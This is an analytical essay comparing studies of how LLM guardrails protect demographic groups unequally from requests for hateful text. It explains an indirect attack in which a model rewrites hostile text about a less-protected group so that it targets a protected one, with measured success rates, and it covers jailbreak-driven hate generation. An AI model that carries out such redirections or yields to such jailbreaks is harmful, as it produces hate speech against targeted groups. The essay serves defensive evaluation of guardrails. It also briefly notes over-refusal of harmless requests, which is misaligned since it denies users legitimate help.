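Some of the numbers changed considerably between versions. Brito and colleagues reported a defence rate of 24 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B in January and 36 per cent in the later version, while the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 4 per cent to 2. The general pattern is the same in both versions, but the exact ratios above are not very reliable.

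### Hateful statements without a disguise

Al Hasan and Biswas also reported weaker protection for disabled people in their audit of open-weight models, published in May 2026, but their detailed figures support this much less clearly than their summary does.

The audit used four public benchmarks and produced about 7.1 million replies, each labelled by two judge models. The results by target group come from ToxiGen, which also supplied the English statements for MiJaBench. In the audit, the models received 250,951 ToxiGen texts without any disguise, about half of them hateful and half harmless. Each model always chose its most likely next word, so its replies did not vary at random.

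The table shows harmful compliance for seven of the models, as a percentage of the hateful prompts about each group. Apart from Llama and DeepSeek, they are mostly regional models: Rakuten is from Japan, Teuken from Europe, Jais and Silma from the Middle East, and Airavata from India.

| Model | Black | Chinese | Jewish | Mexican | Muslim | Women | Mental disability | Physical disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
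| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Rakuten-7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Teuken-7B | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Jais-7B | 2.00 | 3.61 | 2.54 | 2.21 | 1.37 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.08 |
| Silma-9B | 2.91 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 3.65 | 3.14 | 2.47 |
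| Airavata-7B | 3.00 | 2.96 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 8.99 | 3.95 |

Airavata's harmful compliance rate of 8.99 per cent for mental disability is the highest for any group in any model, and more than twice its average of 4.22. In no other model was either disability group clearly the least protected. The five models with the highest overall harmful compliance (the last five in the table) were at or above their own average for mental disability, but below it for physical disability. Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that models consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people therefore depends heavily on Airavata and on the results for mental disability.

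For most of the other models, the rates are too low for a reliable ranking. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 0.20 per cent for women and 0.04 per cent for Muslims, or about 19 and 4 harmful replies to nearly 10,000 hateful prompts per group. The choice of judge could easily matter more than the group, because the second judge's overall rate for this model was ten times higher. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge behind these figures, is also one of the audited models, so it graded some of its own replies.

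The audit corrects refusal rates for the mix of hateful and harmless prompts, as described in the first section. Without this correction, Llama-3-8B would have appeared to protect physically disabled people about 2 points better, relative to women, than it did.

The harmful compliance rate doesn't need this correction, since Al Hasan and Biswas calculated it from hateful prompts alone. But it can still be misleading if the hateful prompts about one group are more severe than those about another, a weakness MiJaBench shares.

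### Why the rankings disagree

Khorramrouz and Levy's template swaps give a third ranking. The table compares all three rankings, using only the audit's five most compliant models because the others produced very few harmful replies.

| Target group | Khorramrouz and Levy: plain requests | Brito and colleagues: disguised attacks in English | Al Hasan and Biswas: undisguised statements |
|---|---|---|---|
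| Mexicans | Among the most protected nationalities | Well protected | Better than average in four of five models |
| Muslims | Among the most protected religions | Above average | Better than average in all five |
| Jews | Among the most protected religions | Average | Mixed |
| Chinese people | Among the most protected nationalities in GPT-4o | Poorly protected | Mixed |
| Women | Among the less protected genders, except in GPT-4o | Slightly below average | Worse than average in all five |
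| People with mental disabilities | Not tested | Least protected | Average or worse in all five |
| People with physical disabilities | Not tested | Poorly protected | Better than average in all five |

The three papers agree fairly well on Mexicans, Muslims and women. They discuss women less than disabled people, but more consistently find that women get below-average protection.

Some of the disagreement about how well models protect Jews comes from the choice of comparison groups. Khorramrouz and Levy compared Jews with nine other religious categories, including Christians, atheists and Taoists, whom models protected less. Brito and colleagues compared them only with other minorities, several of which models protect strongly. Jews can therefore be the best-protected religious group in the first comparison and average in the second. This doesn't explain why Muslims, who were also near the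 top in the template swaps, were nearly 5 points ahead of Jews in MiJaBench's English prompts. The wording may be responsible, since Jews are ahead in Portuguese, where the source statements are different.

The results for Chinese people may conflict mostly because the studies tested different models. Chinese people were among the three most protected nationalities in GPT-4o, but not in Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 70B. MiJaBench's first results did not include GPT-4o or any other proprietary model. They showed Mexicans well protected and Chinese people poorly protected, which fits the template results for Llama, where Mexicans were in the top three.

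The audit found a similar pattern. Its results table lists 22 models, one more than the text mentions. Fourteen of them produced harmful text more often about Chinese people than about Mexicans, three did the reverse, and five had equal rates. But the audit doesn't independently confirm the pattern, because both projects took their English statements from ToxiGen. If ToxiGen's statements about Chinese people are harder to recognise as hateful, both sets of results would be affected.

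The shared source makes it more puzzling that the two projects disagree about Black and disabled people. In MiJaBench, models protected Black people much better than disabled people, yet 15 of the 22 models in the audit produced harmful text slightly more often about Black people than about people with mental disabilities. Many of these differences come from only a few replies, but the 15 models include Llama 3.1 8B, which both projects tested.

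Milder source statements about disabled people could produce both results. An attack built on a mild statement would be harder for a model to detect, which would lower the defence rate in MiJaBench. A model replying to the bare statement would have less hostility to repeat, which would lower harmful compliance in the audit. This is a conjecture, but researchers could easily check it by asking people to rate the hostility of ToxiGen's statements with the group hidden.

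Another possible reason is that a disguised attack includes an instruction to produce prejudiced text, while a bare statement includes no particular task. A model may be good at disagreeing with an insult to disabled people but bad at noticing that a complicated request requires it to write one.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of how models released in the second half of 2026 respond to hateful requests about different groups. The rankings above describe models that are at least one generation old. Those rankings still matter to anyone who downloads the open-weight models, because a developer can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

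The closest recent evidence concerns requests involving power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models in October, half from American and half from Chinese developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In some requests users wanted another party to lose power, in others they wanted to take that power for themselves, and in a third kind they wanted to gain power at nobody's expense. For comparison, *PowerBench* also included requests that models tend to refuse for reasons unrelated to power.

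To test the effect of nationality, the researchers gave the user's country in the model's instructions and the target's country in the request, then swapped the two. When the user only wanted the target to lose power, the odds of refusal were 17 per cent lower if the user was from China or one of its allies and the target was from the US or one of its allies than when the countries were swapped. Swapping two neutral countries made no detectable difference, and neither did any nationality swap in the comparison requests.

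Martorell and colleagues also estimated the effects of the user's country and the target's country separately. Most of the bias against the US came from models protecting American targets least. Similarly, in the template swaps on 2024 models, Americans were among the nationalities with the fewest refusals. Models refused requests involving China or its allies more often, whether those countries were the user's or the target's.

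But these differences are much smaller than those in MiJaBench. Refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. The size of the target mattered far more. Refusals of attempts to take power rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

The small nationality gaps can't show that newer guardrails now treat groups equally in requests for hateful text. The requests tested were for power, none involved illegal or harmful means, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Martorell and colleagues sent each request only once and didn't try to get around refusals, but they warn that users could learn which identities draw fewer refusals and word their requests accordingly.

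## Can text about a less-protected group be redirected at a protected one?

Yes, Llama 3.1 70B can do this, and it seems to be the only model anyone has tested. Khorramrouz and Levy gave the model hostile text it had written about one group and had it change the target to a group it had refused to attack. Two annotators judged about 90 per cent of the rewrites successful, on average. This is good evidence that Llama would redirect such text, but weaker evidence that selective refusal caused this, because the test didn't compare the method with other ways of getting the same result.

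### How the attack works

The indirect attack replaces one request that the model refuses with two that it accepts. For example, a user who can't get a hostile article about Jews might get one about Taoists, then have the model rewrite it to be about Jews.

The editing request looks very different from the one the model refused because it asks for a change to an existing text, which already contains nearly all the hostility. A guardrail that responds mainly to the task therefore has little to detect. But the request still names the protected group, so a guardrail could in principle catch the combination of a hostile text and a new target.

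Khorramrouz and Levy put the hostile text into a new prompt, so it reached the model as material from the user. This step doesn't require the model to have written the text, which could instead come from a website or from another model with weaker guardrails.

### The test on Llama 3.1 70B

A template qualified for the test if Llama had refused it for at least one group and complied for another within the same attribute, such as sexual orientation. A joke template would qualify if Llama mocked heterosexuals but refused to mock lesbians. Mocking heterosexuals but refusing to mock a nationality would not be enough, because those groups fall under different attributes.

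The two graduate students who had labelled replies in the main experiment then judged 500 attempts. One counted 94.09 per cent as successful and the other 84.93 per cent, for an average of 89.51 per cent. They agreed on 86.76 per cent of the texts, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

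The score is low because both annotators said "success" so often. Two people labelling at random, at the same rates as these annotators, would agree on about 81 per cent of the texts. The annotators did only 6 percentage points better, out of a possible 19.

The individual verdicts can be reconstructed from the published percentages. The percentages fit a total of 491 texts, so the calculation probably left out nine of the 500 attempts.

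| | Stricter annotator: success | Stricter annotator: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **More lenient annotator: success** | 407 | 55 |
| **More lenient annotator: failure** | 10 | 19 |

Both annotators judged the attack successful in 407 texts, or 83 per cent, which is a reasonable cautious estimate of its success rate. They agreed much less on failures. At least one saw a failure in 84 texts, but both did in only 19.

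Khorramrouz and Levy found that in the disputed texts, Llama had changed the target but had also made the text milder. In one case, a dialogue meant to belittle men became a conversation in which transgender women describe slights they have experienced, and most of the hostility towards the target was gone. An annotator who looks only for the new target will count this as a success, but one who looks for harm may not.

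Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure severity, so some of the 407 agreed successes may also be milder than the originals. If Llama often softened text as it changed the target, its guardrail was still partly effective during the rewrite.

### What the success rate leaves out

The 90 per cent figure applies only to templates that Llama refused for some groups and fulfilled for others. Llama refused 292 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities and 455 for all five sexual orientations, which left no text to redirect. Even if every other template had qualified and the success rate had held, the attack would have worked on at most 57 per cent of the nationality templates and 39 per cent of the sexual orientation ones. The true shares must be lower, since Llama fulfilled some of the remaining templates for every group. But these limits apply only to a user who depends on Llama for the starting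 text.

Khorramrouz and Levy also did not compare the attack with simply resending a refused request. They sent each original request to Llama once, at a setting that lets its replies vary. Suppose Llama refuses a template 60 per cent of the time and complies 40 per cent, whichever nationality it names. Over 21 nationalities, it would almost certainly refuse at least once and comply at least once. The template would then qualify for the attack even though the model treated every nationality alike, and a user who resent a refused request would succeed 40 per cent of the time without redirecting anything. The indirect attack probably succeeds more often than that, but nobody knows by how much.

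A more important omission is a test with hostile text that Llama did not write. If Llama redirected equally hostile text from a website just as readily, its willingness to write about Taoists would only save the attacker some effort, and making its refusals more even would not stop the attack. If Llama refused more often when the text came from a website, selective refusal would be an essential part of the problem.

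The test also covers only English text and one 2024 model, Llama 3.1, and Khorramrouz and Levy warn that the result may not generalise. No one appears to have published a replication on a later model, and the abstract of their July 2026 version still gives the result for Llama 3.1 alone.

### Do newer models edit harmful text?

Text about a less-protected group can often be redirected at a protected one, although the best evidence doesn't involve a change of target. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. They used an uncensored model to write harmful texts in ten categories and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They then attached each text to nine ordinary tasks, such as translating it, summarising it or writing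 a story from it.

On average across the models, translation produced a harmful reply for 51 per cent of the texts. Tasks that depend heavily on the supplied text, such as translation, were more likely to produce harmful replies than tasks in which the model takes a theme from the text but relies mostly on its own knowledge. Changing the target group falls somewhere between the two, since it keeps most of the text but adds new claims about a different group.

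Chu and colleagues think the cause is that developers mainly train models to refuse harmful tasks. Models learn that translating or polishing a document is normal, so they do it whatever the document contains. Explicitly telling models to check whether the material was safe substantially reduced harmful replies, which supports this explanation. The models could evidently detect much of the harm but did not act on it by default.

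The results for Llama are harder to reconcile. Llama 3 was the most resistant model in this study, giving harmful replies to a harmful text on an average of only 0.18 of the nine tasks, compared with 3.9 for Qwen3. Yet in Khorramrouz and Levy's study, Llama 3.1 70B redirected hostile text about 90 per cent of the time.

The choice of texts may explain much of the difference. Chu and colleagues used texts that a classifier had marked as harmful, while the indirect attack used texts that Llama itself had written. A model will probably edit a text that it would also write, so the indirect attack may have succeeded so often in large part because its starting texts were mild.

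One task came close to changing the target by asking for posts about an invented ethnic group, on the theme of the supplied text. Chu and colleagues used fictitious groups to avoid offending real people. But a model can't have learned to protect a group that doesn't exist, so the results can't show whether naming a protected group would have triggered a refusal.

Some of the harmful replies in this study were not clearly mistakes. Chu and colleagues hold models to the standard of professional translators, citing a code of ethics that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. But historians need translations of propaganda and moderators need summaries of abuse, and a model that refused all hateful text could not help them.

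### Does OpenAI allow a change of target?

OpenAI's rules appear to forbid this kind of redirection, although they deliberately treat editing more leniently than writing. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, a model should carry out limited requests to transform text the user supplies, such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising or correcting grammar, even if it would normally refuse to write that text.

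OpenAI reasons that users who already have a text gain little from a translation or a tidier copy, which many other tools could give them. It also cites legitimate uses such as content moderation.

Under this permission, the model may use only material from the user's own input, and it must not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts. The permission covers only what OpenAI calls restricted and sensitive content. It does not override other rules, including the one against hateful content that targets people by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or similar characteristics.

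OpenAI's examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore, and it is debatable whether hateful content also counts. If it does not, the ban on hateful content applies in full and the model must refuse to redirect the text. If it does, the model may translate a hateful article about Taoists for a user who already has it. But rewriting the article to target Jews would create disallowed content that the user does not already have, so OpenAI's reason for allowing the translation would not apply.

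Changing only the group's name still seems to add hateful content. A text is hateful because of its claims about a group, and the claim about Jews is new even if most of the words are old. One could object that the user supplied both the text and the new name, so a word processor could have done the same job, but this seems too literal. The objection also fails if the model changes anything besides the name, since it then has to invent details about the new target.

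The request for the original article would usually break OpenAI's rules too, because the ban on hateful content is not limited to minorities. OpenAI's examples include a request for reasons to put Christians in camps and one for a flatmate advert that excludes White people. A user also can't appeal to the model's earlier compliance, because under the *Model Spec* a model should not let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

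OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule on transforming text in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not describe.

No published test seems to show whether OpenAI's models follow the rule in practice when the target of a text is changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models still fall short of the Model Spec. Training can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new context. OpenAI's rules don't explain Llama's behaviour, since Meta develops Llama.

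### What the model adds to a word replacement

Anyone can redirect a text by replacing the name of the group, without using a language model. For short, generic text, this may work about as well as the indirect attack. Khorramrouz and Levy chose templates that could apply to any group, so the resulting texts are probably easier than most to convert by hand. Replacing the name also has an advantage for an attacker, because it never makes the text milder.

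Longer texts tend to contain details that fit only the original target. In one of Khorramrouz and Levy's examples, Llama rewrote an invented news report that blamed Taoists for global conflicts so that it blamed Jews instead. It also changed a made-up expert's surname and replaced a Taoist concept with a Jewish one. Changing only the name of the religion would have left the report accusing Jews of spreading Taoist ideas.

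A person who knew something about both groups could make the same changes in a few minutes, so for a single text the model saves only a little effort and some research. It saves more for someone who wants hundreds of texts. Find-and-replace is just as fast, but it produces near-identical copies that a website can easily match with each other, while a model can adapt each copy differently.

Nobody has measured how much this helps an attacker. A simple way would be to have readers compare texts redirected by a model with texts redirected by a person, without knowing which was which. Khorramrouz and Levy report a success rate for the model but don't compare it with a person's.

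### Other sources of hateful text

Redirection matters less if the user can get hateful text about the protected group directly from another model. *HateBench* (Shen et al., 2025) collected text about 34 identity groups from six language models and tested whether hate speech detectors could recognise the hateful parts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., 2026) repeated the work with the same six models and three newer ones.

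Becker and colleagues sent each model 1,836 requests. Half of the underlying prompts were negative about the group and half were positive or neutral. They sent every prompt plain and inside two known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a guardrail. The table shows how many replies were hateful.

| Model | Shen and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
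| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 7B | 551 | 857 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. People labelled the original replies, while GPT-5-mini labelled the new ones, and it was more likely to call a harmless text hateful than to call a hateful text harmless. Becker and colleagues used the same versions of the four open-weight models that both studies tested, so the change in labelling may account for part of the apparent rise in those models. Mistral's total of hateful replies is also higher than the 918 negative requests it received, so some of those replies must be labelling errors or responses to prompts that were not hostile.

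Even so, the difference between zero and several hundred is too large for labelling errors to explain. Someone willing to run a small open-weight model can get hateful text with old jailbreaks, so they have little need for redirection. In the new dataset, the choice of group made only a moderate difference. After Becker and colleagues excluded refusals, the hateful share ranged from about 38 to 53 per cent across groups.

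GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful text in these tests, so an attacker would have had none of their output to redirect at another group. Becker and colleagues did not test whether these models would change the target of hateful text from another source. That test would be more informative for a model that refuses direct requests about every group.

Shen and colleagues also simulated two kinds of automated hate campaign. In one, the attacker altered machine-written hate speech so that detectors would miss it. In the other, the attacker built an imitation of a detector and used it to refine the text. Becker and colleagues broadly confirmed the results, though they think biases in the data led the original paper to overestimate the problem slightly. They also found that OpenAI's newer moderation classifier resisted these campaigns slightly better than its predecessor.

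These laboratory simulations show that an attacker can automatically reword hateful text to make it harder to detect, though neither changed the text's target. An attacker could plausibly do the same with redirected text, which would give a language model a clearer advantage over find-and-replace than it has for a single article.

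## Must a guardrail treat groups equally to be effective?

A guardrail doesn't strictly have to treat groups equally to be effective. It has to protect every group well, and equal treatment doesn't guarantee that, because a guardrail can fail all groups at the same rate. But a model that readily writes hateful text about one group also endangers other groups if it will change the text's target.

### From redirection to equality

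Khorramrouz and Levy argue that guardrails "cannot be effective unless they perform equally, regardless of demographic groups". Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A model refuses a hateful request about one group but fulfils it for another.
2. A user can have the model change the target of the text it wrote.
3. The user then has hateful text about the group that the model had refused to attack.
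4. The guardrail therefore works for nobody unless it works equally for everybody.

In the test on Llama 3.1 70B, annotators judged about 90 per cent of redirections successful, which supports the first three steps for that model. The fourth doesn't follow. Because of redirection, weak protection for one group puts other groups at risk, but a developer can strengthen that protection without making all the refusal rates equal. Khorramrouz and Levy may mean that guardrails must perform equally well for all groups, which is easier to defend.

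They also argue that selective refusal is unfair, even if nobody changes the target of the text. A model that refuses to stereotype Mexicans but stereotypes French people reinforces prejudice against the French. Refusing every request to change a target would keep the well-protected groups safe, but the model would still be unfair to the rest. Equal treatment alone doesn't make a guardrail effective, since a model that wrote hateful text about anyone on request would treat all groups equally and protect none of them.

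### A model with two groups

A calculation shows how much treating groups equally matters for security. Suppose a user wants hateful text about group g, which a language model usually refuses to write, and there is one other group, h. Let c_g and c_h be the chances that the model complies with a direct request about each group, and let t be the chance that it rewrites a text about one group to target the other. The user asks once for text about g. If the model refuses, the user asks for text about h and then tries to get the model to rewrite it to target g.

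The direct request fails with probability 1 − c_g. The indirect attack needs the model both to comply and to redirect the text, so it fails with probability 1 − c_h·t. If the two outcomes are independent, the user comes away with nothing only when both attempts fail:

chance of obtaining text about g = 1 − (1 − c_g)(1 − c_h·t)

With compliance rates of 5 per cent for g and 60 per cent for h, and t = 0.9, the chance of obtaining text about g is 1 − (0.95 × 0.46), or about 56 per cent. A test of direct requests alone would have given 5 per cent. Exchanging g and h in the formula gives the chance of obtaining text about h. The compliance rates in the table are invented, and only t = 0.9 is close to a measured value.

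| Compliance for g | Compliance for h | t | Chance of text about g | Chance of text about h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.9 | 56% | 62% |
| 32.5% | 32.5% | 0.9 | 52% | 52% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.9 | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.9 | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.1 | 11% | 60% |

Equalising the rates achieves little by itself here. Moving both groups to the average rate of 32.5 per cent makes g only 4 points safer, and setting both at 60 per cent leaves both worse off than before. Lowering h's rate to the one g already had is more effective.

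The chance of obtaining text about g can never fall below c_h·t. With t at 0.9, a developer who wants to keep that chance under 10 per cent has to get compliance for h below about 11 per cent, however firmly the model refuses direct requests about g. Even a developer who cared only about g should start by reducing compliance for h. In the first row of the table, eliminating the remaining 5 per cent of direct compliance for g lowers the risk to g from 56 to 54 per cent, while taking 5 points off the rate for h lowers it to 52 per cent.

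Unequal protection can also be better than equal protection. If the model complies 1 per cent of the time for g and 5 per cent for h, the chance of obtaining text is about 5.5 per cent for g and 5.9 per cent for h. Both are lower than the 9 per cent that results when the model complies 5 per cent of the time for each group. A guardrail therefore need not perform equally to be effective, at least if "equally" means at the same rate.

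The other option is to make redirection harder. Reducing t from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the risk to g from 56 to 11 per cent, but it barely reduces the risk to h, because a user who wants text about h can ask for it directly.

All these figures describe one round of attempts. If the model's replies vary independently each time, a user needs 1.8 rounds on average in the first row and about 11 when both rates are 5 per cent. Lower rates slow an attack but don't stop a user who can keep trying.

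### Equal rates and equal decisions

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that refusals for different groups are independent. A model is more likely to refuse a vicious request than a mild one, whichever group the request names, so a user who fails with group g will often fail with the same request about group h.

This matters more as the number of groups grows. With 21 groups, a 5 per cent compliance rate for each and t = 0.9, a user would have a 62 per cent chance of obtaining text about any chosen group if the model's decisions were independent, because they could try 20 others. If the model instead made the same decision for every group, the user's chance would be 5 per cent, because the other 95 per cent of the time it would refuse the request for all 21 groups and leave no text to redirect.

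Real models are somewhere in between. In Khorramrouz and Levy's experiment, about 86 per cent of the replies that people labelled were full refusals. At that rate, a model that decided independently for each group would refuse only about 34 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities. The three models actually refused between 292 and 446. The comparison is rough because the 86 per cent is an average over models and attributes, but refusal clearly depends heavily on the request as well as the group.

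This suggests that the argument for equality is better made about decisions on individual requests than about overall refusal rates. A model can have the same refusal rate for two groups but refuse different requests about each, and a user can exploit every difference. Suppose both rates are 32.5 per cent. If decisions about the two groups are independent, the chance of obtaining text about g is 52 per cent. If the model always makes the same decision about both groups, the chance is 32.5 per cent, because redirection adds nothing.

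Khorramrouz and Levy recommend that guardrails judge a request by its content and intent instead of by the group it names. If a guardrail did this consistently, an attacker would gain nothing by switching groups, although the guardrail could still be too lenient with everyone. Average refusal rates can't show whether a model meets this standard. Testing that requires comparing refusals across groups for each request, with enough repetitions to separate real differences from random variation.

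### Claims that do not transfer

The value of t also depends on the text, and the only measured value comes from generic templates that suit any group.

Some hateful material is specific to one group's history. Holocaust denial is about the murder of Jews, so a model can't produce it by changing the target of an article about Taoists. Blackface is specific to Black people. For such material, t is close to zero, and the chance of obtaining it is roughly the chance that the model complies with a direct request. Strong direct protection for one group is therefore useful even when protection for other groups is weak.

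Redirection can also make a text more harmful. The invented news report that Llama rewrote originally accused Taoists of causing global conflicts, which is merely odd. With Jews as the target, the report repeats a conspiracy theory with a long history. Nobody appears to have measured how often redirection has this effect.

### Starting from a group that nobody protects

Even if a guardrail treated all demographic groups equally, it might not stop the indirect attack, because the starting text doesn't have to be about a demographic group. It could be about estate agents, supporters of a football club or a people invented for a fantasy novel.

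Rules on hateful content usually leave out occupational groups. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, for example, covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, disability, caste and sexual orientation, but not occupation. A guardrail built on a similar list would have no basis for refusing a harsh piece about estate agents. Models do seem lenient about high-status professions, judging by the jokes about lawyers that Kim and colleagues obtained.

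Nobody appears to have tested whether hostile text about an occupation can be redirected at a religion or a nationality. This would probably work less well than redirecting text from one religion to another, since complaints about estate agents, for example, tend to concern fees and sales tactics. Text about an invented people seems more promising for an attacker, who can choose that people's supposed traits to suit the real target.

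If an attacker brings hostile text from elsewhere, c_h is effectively 100 per cent. With c_g at 5 per cent and t at 0.9, the attacker has about a 90 per cent chance of obtaining text about g, even if the model refuses 95 per cent of direct requests about each group. Reducing t to 0.1 lowers this chance to about 15 per cent. To stop this attacker, the guardrail has to recognise the redirection.

A developer could try to close these loopholes by making the model refuse all hostile text about anyone, but the model would be useless for writing satire, villains' dialogue or complaints about landlords.

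### Equal rules or weighted protection?

The security argument shows that every group needs reasonably strong protection. Whether some groups should get more than that is a separate question of fairness, which people were debating long before language models existed.

Supporters of equal rules hold that each person has the same claim not to be demeaned for belonging to a group. They can also argue that a group's position depends on where its members live. Christians are a majority in the United States and a small minority in Pakistan, and a model used in both countries often can't determine where people will read its output. Weighted protection also requires somebody to rank the groups, and whoever does so can change the ranking.

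Supporters of weighted protection reply that the same words harm some groups more than others. Contempt for a group whose members already face violence or exclusion can add to both, while contempt for a dominant group rarely leads to its members losing their jobs or their safety. On this view, applying the same rule to every group doesn't protect them equally.

People disagree most about mild hostility. Few people on either side would want a model to write a call for violence against any group, and how much the harm differs between targets matters less when the text is that severe. It matters more for jokes, stereotypes and expressions of contempt, which are also the requests models seem most likely to treat unevenly.

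Judging requests by their content does not avoid the dispute, because someone who thinks harm depends on the target will count the target as part of the content.

Weighted protection also makes redirection more dangerous. If a guardrail allows contemptuous text about men on the grounds that it does little harm, a user can then ask the model to rewrite that text about gay people, where it would do more harm. Anyone who favours weighting therefore has a particular reason to want models to refuse the rewrite.

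### Facebook's change in 2020

Facebook has tried both approaches, and its experience shows how an equal rule can protect groups unequally. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described the company's plans from internal documents. Until then, Facebook's rules and software did not distinguish groups often targeted by hate speech from other groups, so a comment calling white people stupid counted the same as an antisemitic slur.

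According to internal documents reported in the Press Herald, the software detected comments denigrating white people more aggressively than attacks on any other group. During the protests over the killing of George Floyd in June 2020, two of the three derogatory terms it removed most often were insults for white people. It removed slurs against Black, Jewish and transgender people less often. These deletion counts partly reflect how often people used each term, so they don't prove that the software missed a larger share of the other slurs.

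The software also removed posts in which Black users described discrimination, because such posts often criticised white people. Some users began to misspell "white" or avoid the word. Danielle Citron, a law professor who reviewed the documents for the reporters, argued that people can't discuss racism if blunt algorithms filter out the discussion.

Facebook's engineers responded by scoring attacks by how harmful people perceived them to be. For instance, a statement of disgust at gay people received a higher priority than one comparing men to pigs. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day.

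Facebook weighted its enforcement but kept a written rule that treated groups equally. Contempt for white people still counted as hate speech, and users could still report it. Facebook told Fox Business that it would continue to review reported posts and remove those that broke its policies (*Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*).

That compromise would be hard to copy in a language model. A platform can leave a mild post up and have a human review it if somebody complains, but a model has to decide at once whether to write the text, and the user who asked for hateful text won't report it. A model's output about one group can also be used to write an attack on another, whereas a platform that leaves up contempt for men doesn't make it easier to post contempt for gay people.

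Citron's argument is also weaker for models. Deleting a post silences someone who is describing their own life, but a user can still write the text that a model refuses to write. The argument still applies when models refuse harmless requests, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that some models do this in response to group names alone. That is a reason for guardrails to distinguish criticism from hatred more accurately, not to allow more hatred of white people.

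### Meta's change in 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed the written rule. According to Fortune (2025), the new policy allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Meta cited political and religious debate about transgender and gay people as its reason. It kept its bans on Holocaust denial and blackface but deleted a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and may in some cases promote violence offline.

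Meta's exception is neutral only in form. It would also let someone call straight people mentally ill, but hardly anyone does, while gay and transgender people hear that accusation often. The wording also implies that the rules still prohibit the same allegation when it is based on race or religion, so protection now depends on the characteristic under attack. The digital rights group EFF criticised Meta for applying its new free-speech standard selectively, particularly for allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people.

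Meta's policy also protects refugees, migrants and asylum seekers from the most severe attacks but not generally from milder ones, and it protects age only in combination with another characteristic. Partial protection can still require Meta to remove content. In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* that Meta had to remove a deepfake it had left up, because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

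In 2020 Facebook relaxed enforcement that protected groups it considered less at risk, and in 2025 Meta relaxed a rule that had mostly protected people at greater risk. This supports the worry that how groups are weighted depends on who ranks them. But it doesn't support relying on equal rules alone, because Meta made the 2025 change through a formally neutral exception.

### The US government's position

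The US government has taken a position closer to equal treatment, though without mentioning hate speech. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order doesn't regulate models sold to anyone else.

One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request was about people of other races. Both requests are harmless, so the failing is over-refusal. The order condemns discrimination by race or sex, but it doesn't mention a model that writes insults about white people and refuses to write them about others.

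It is unclear whether weighted protection would break the order. The order criticises "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts AI output, and it forbids developers from intentionally building ideological judgements into a model's replies. A policy of refusing more often on behalf of marginalised groups could count as such a judgement. But the order exempts judgements that the user can readily find out about, and developers can meet this condition by publishing documents such as a model's instructions or specifications. A developer that openly explained its weighting might therefore comply. The ban doesn't seem to cover unintended gaps in protection.

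In a follow-up memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into new contracts (Vought, 2025). An agency that wants more than the basic documents can ask which kinds of output a vendor's safety filters restrict and request the results of bias tests, such as one that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

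The closest official counterpart to an identity swap is a contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). It requires vendors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts where feasible, and to correct material bias at their own expense. The clause doesn't specify whether the tests should include hateful requests.

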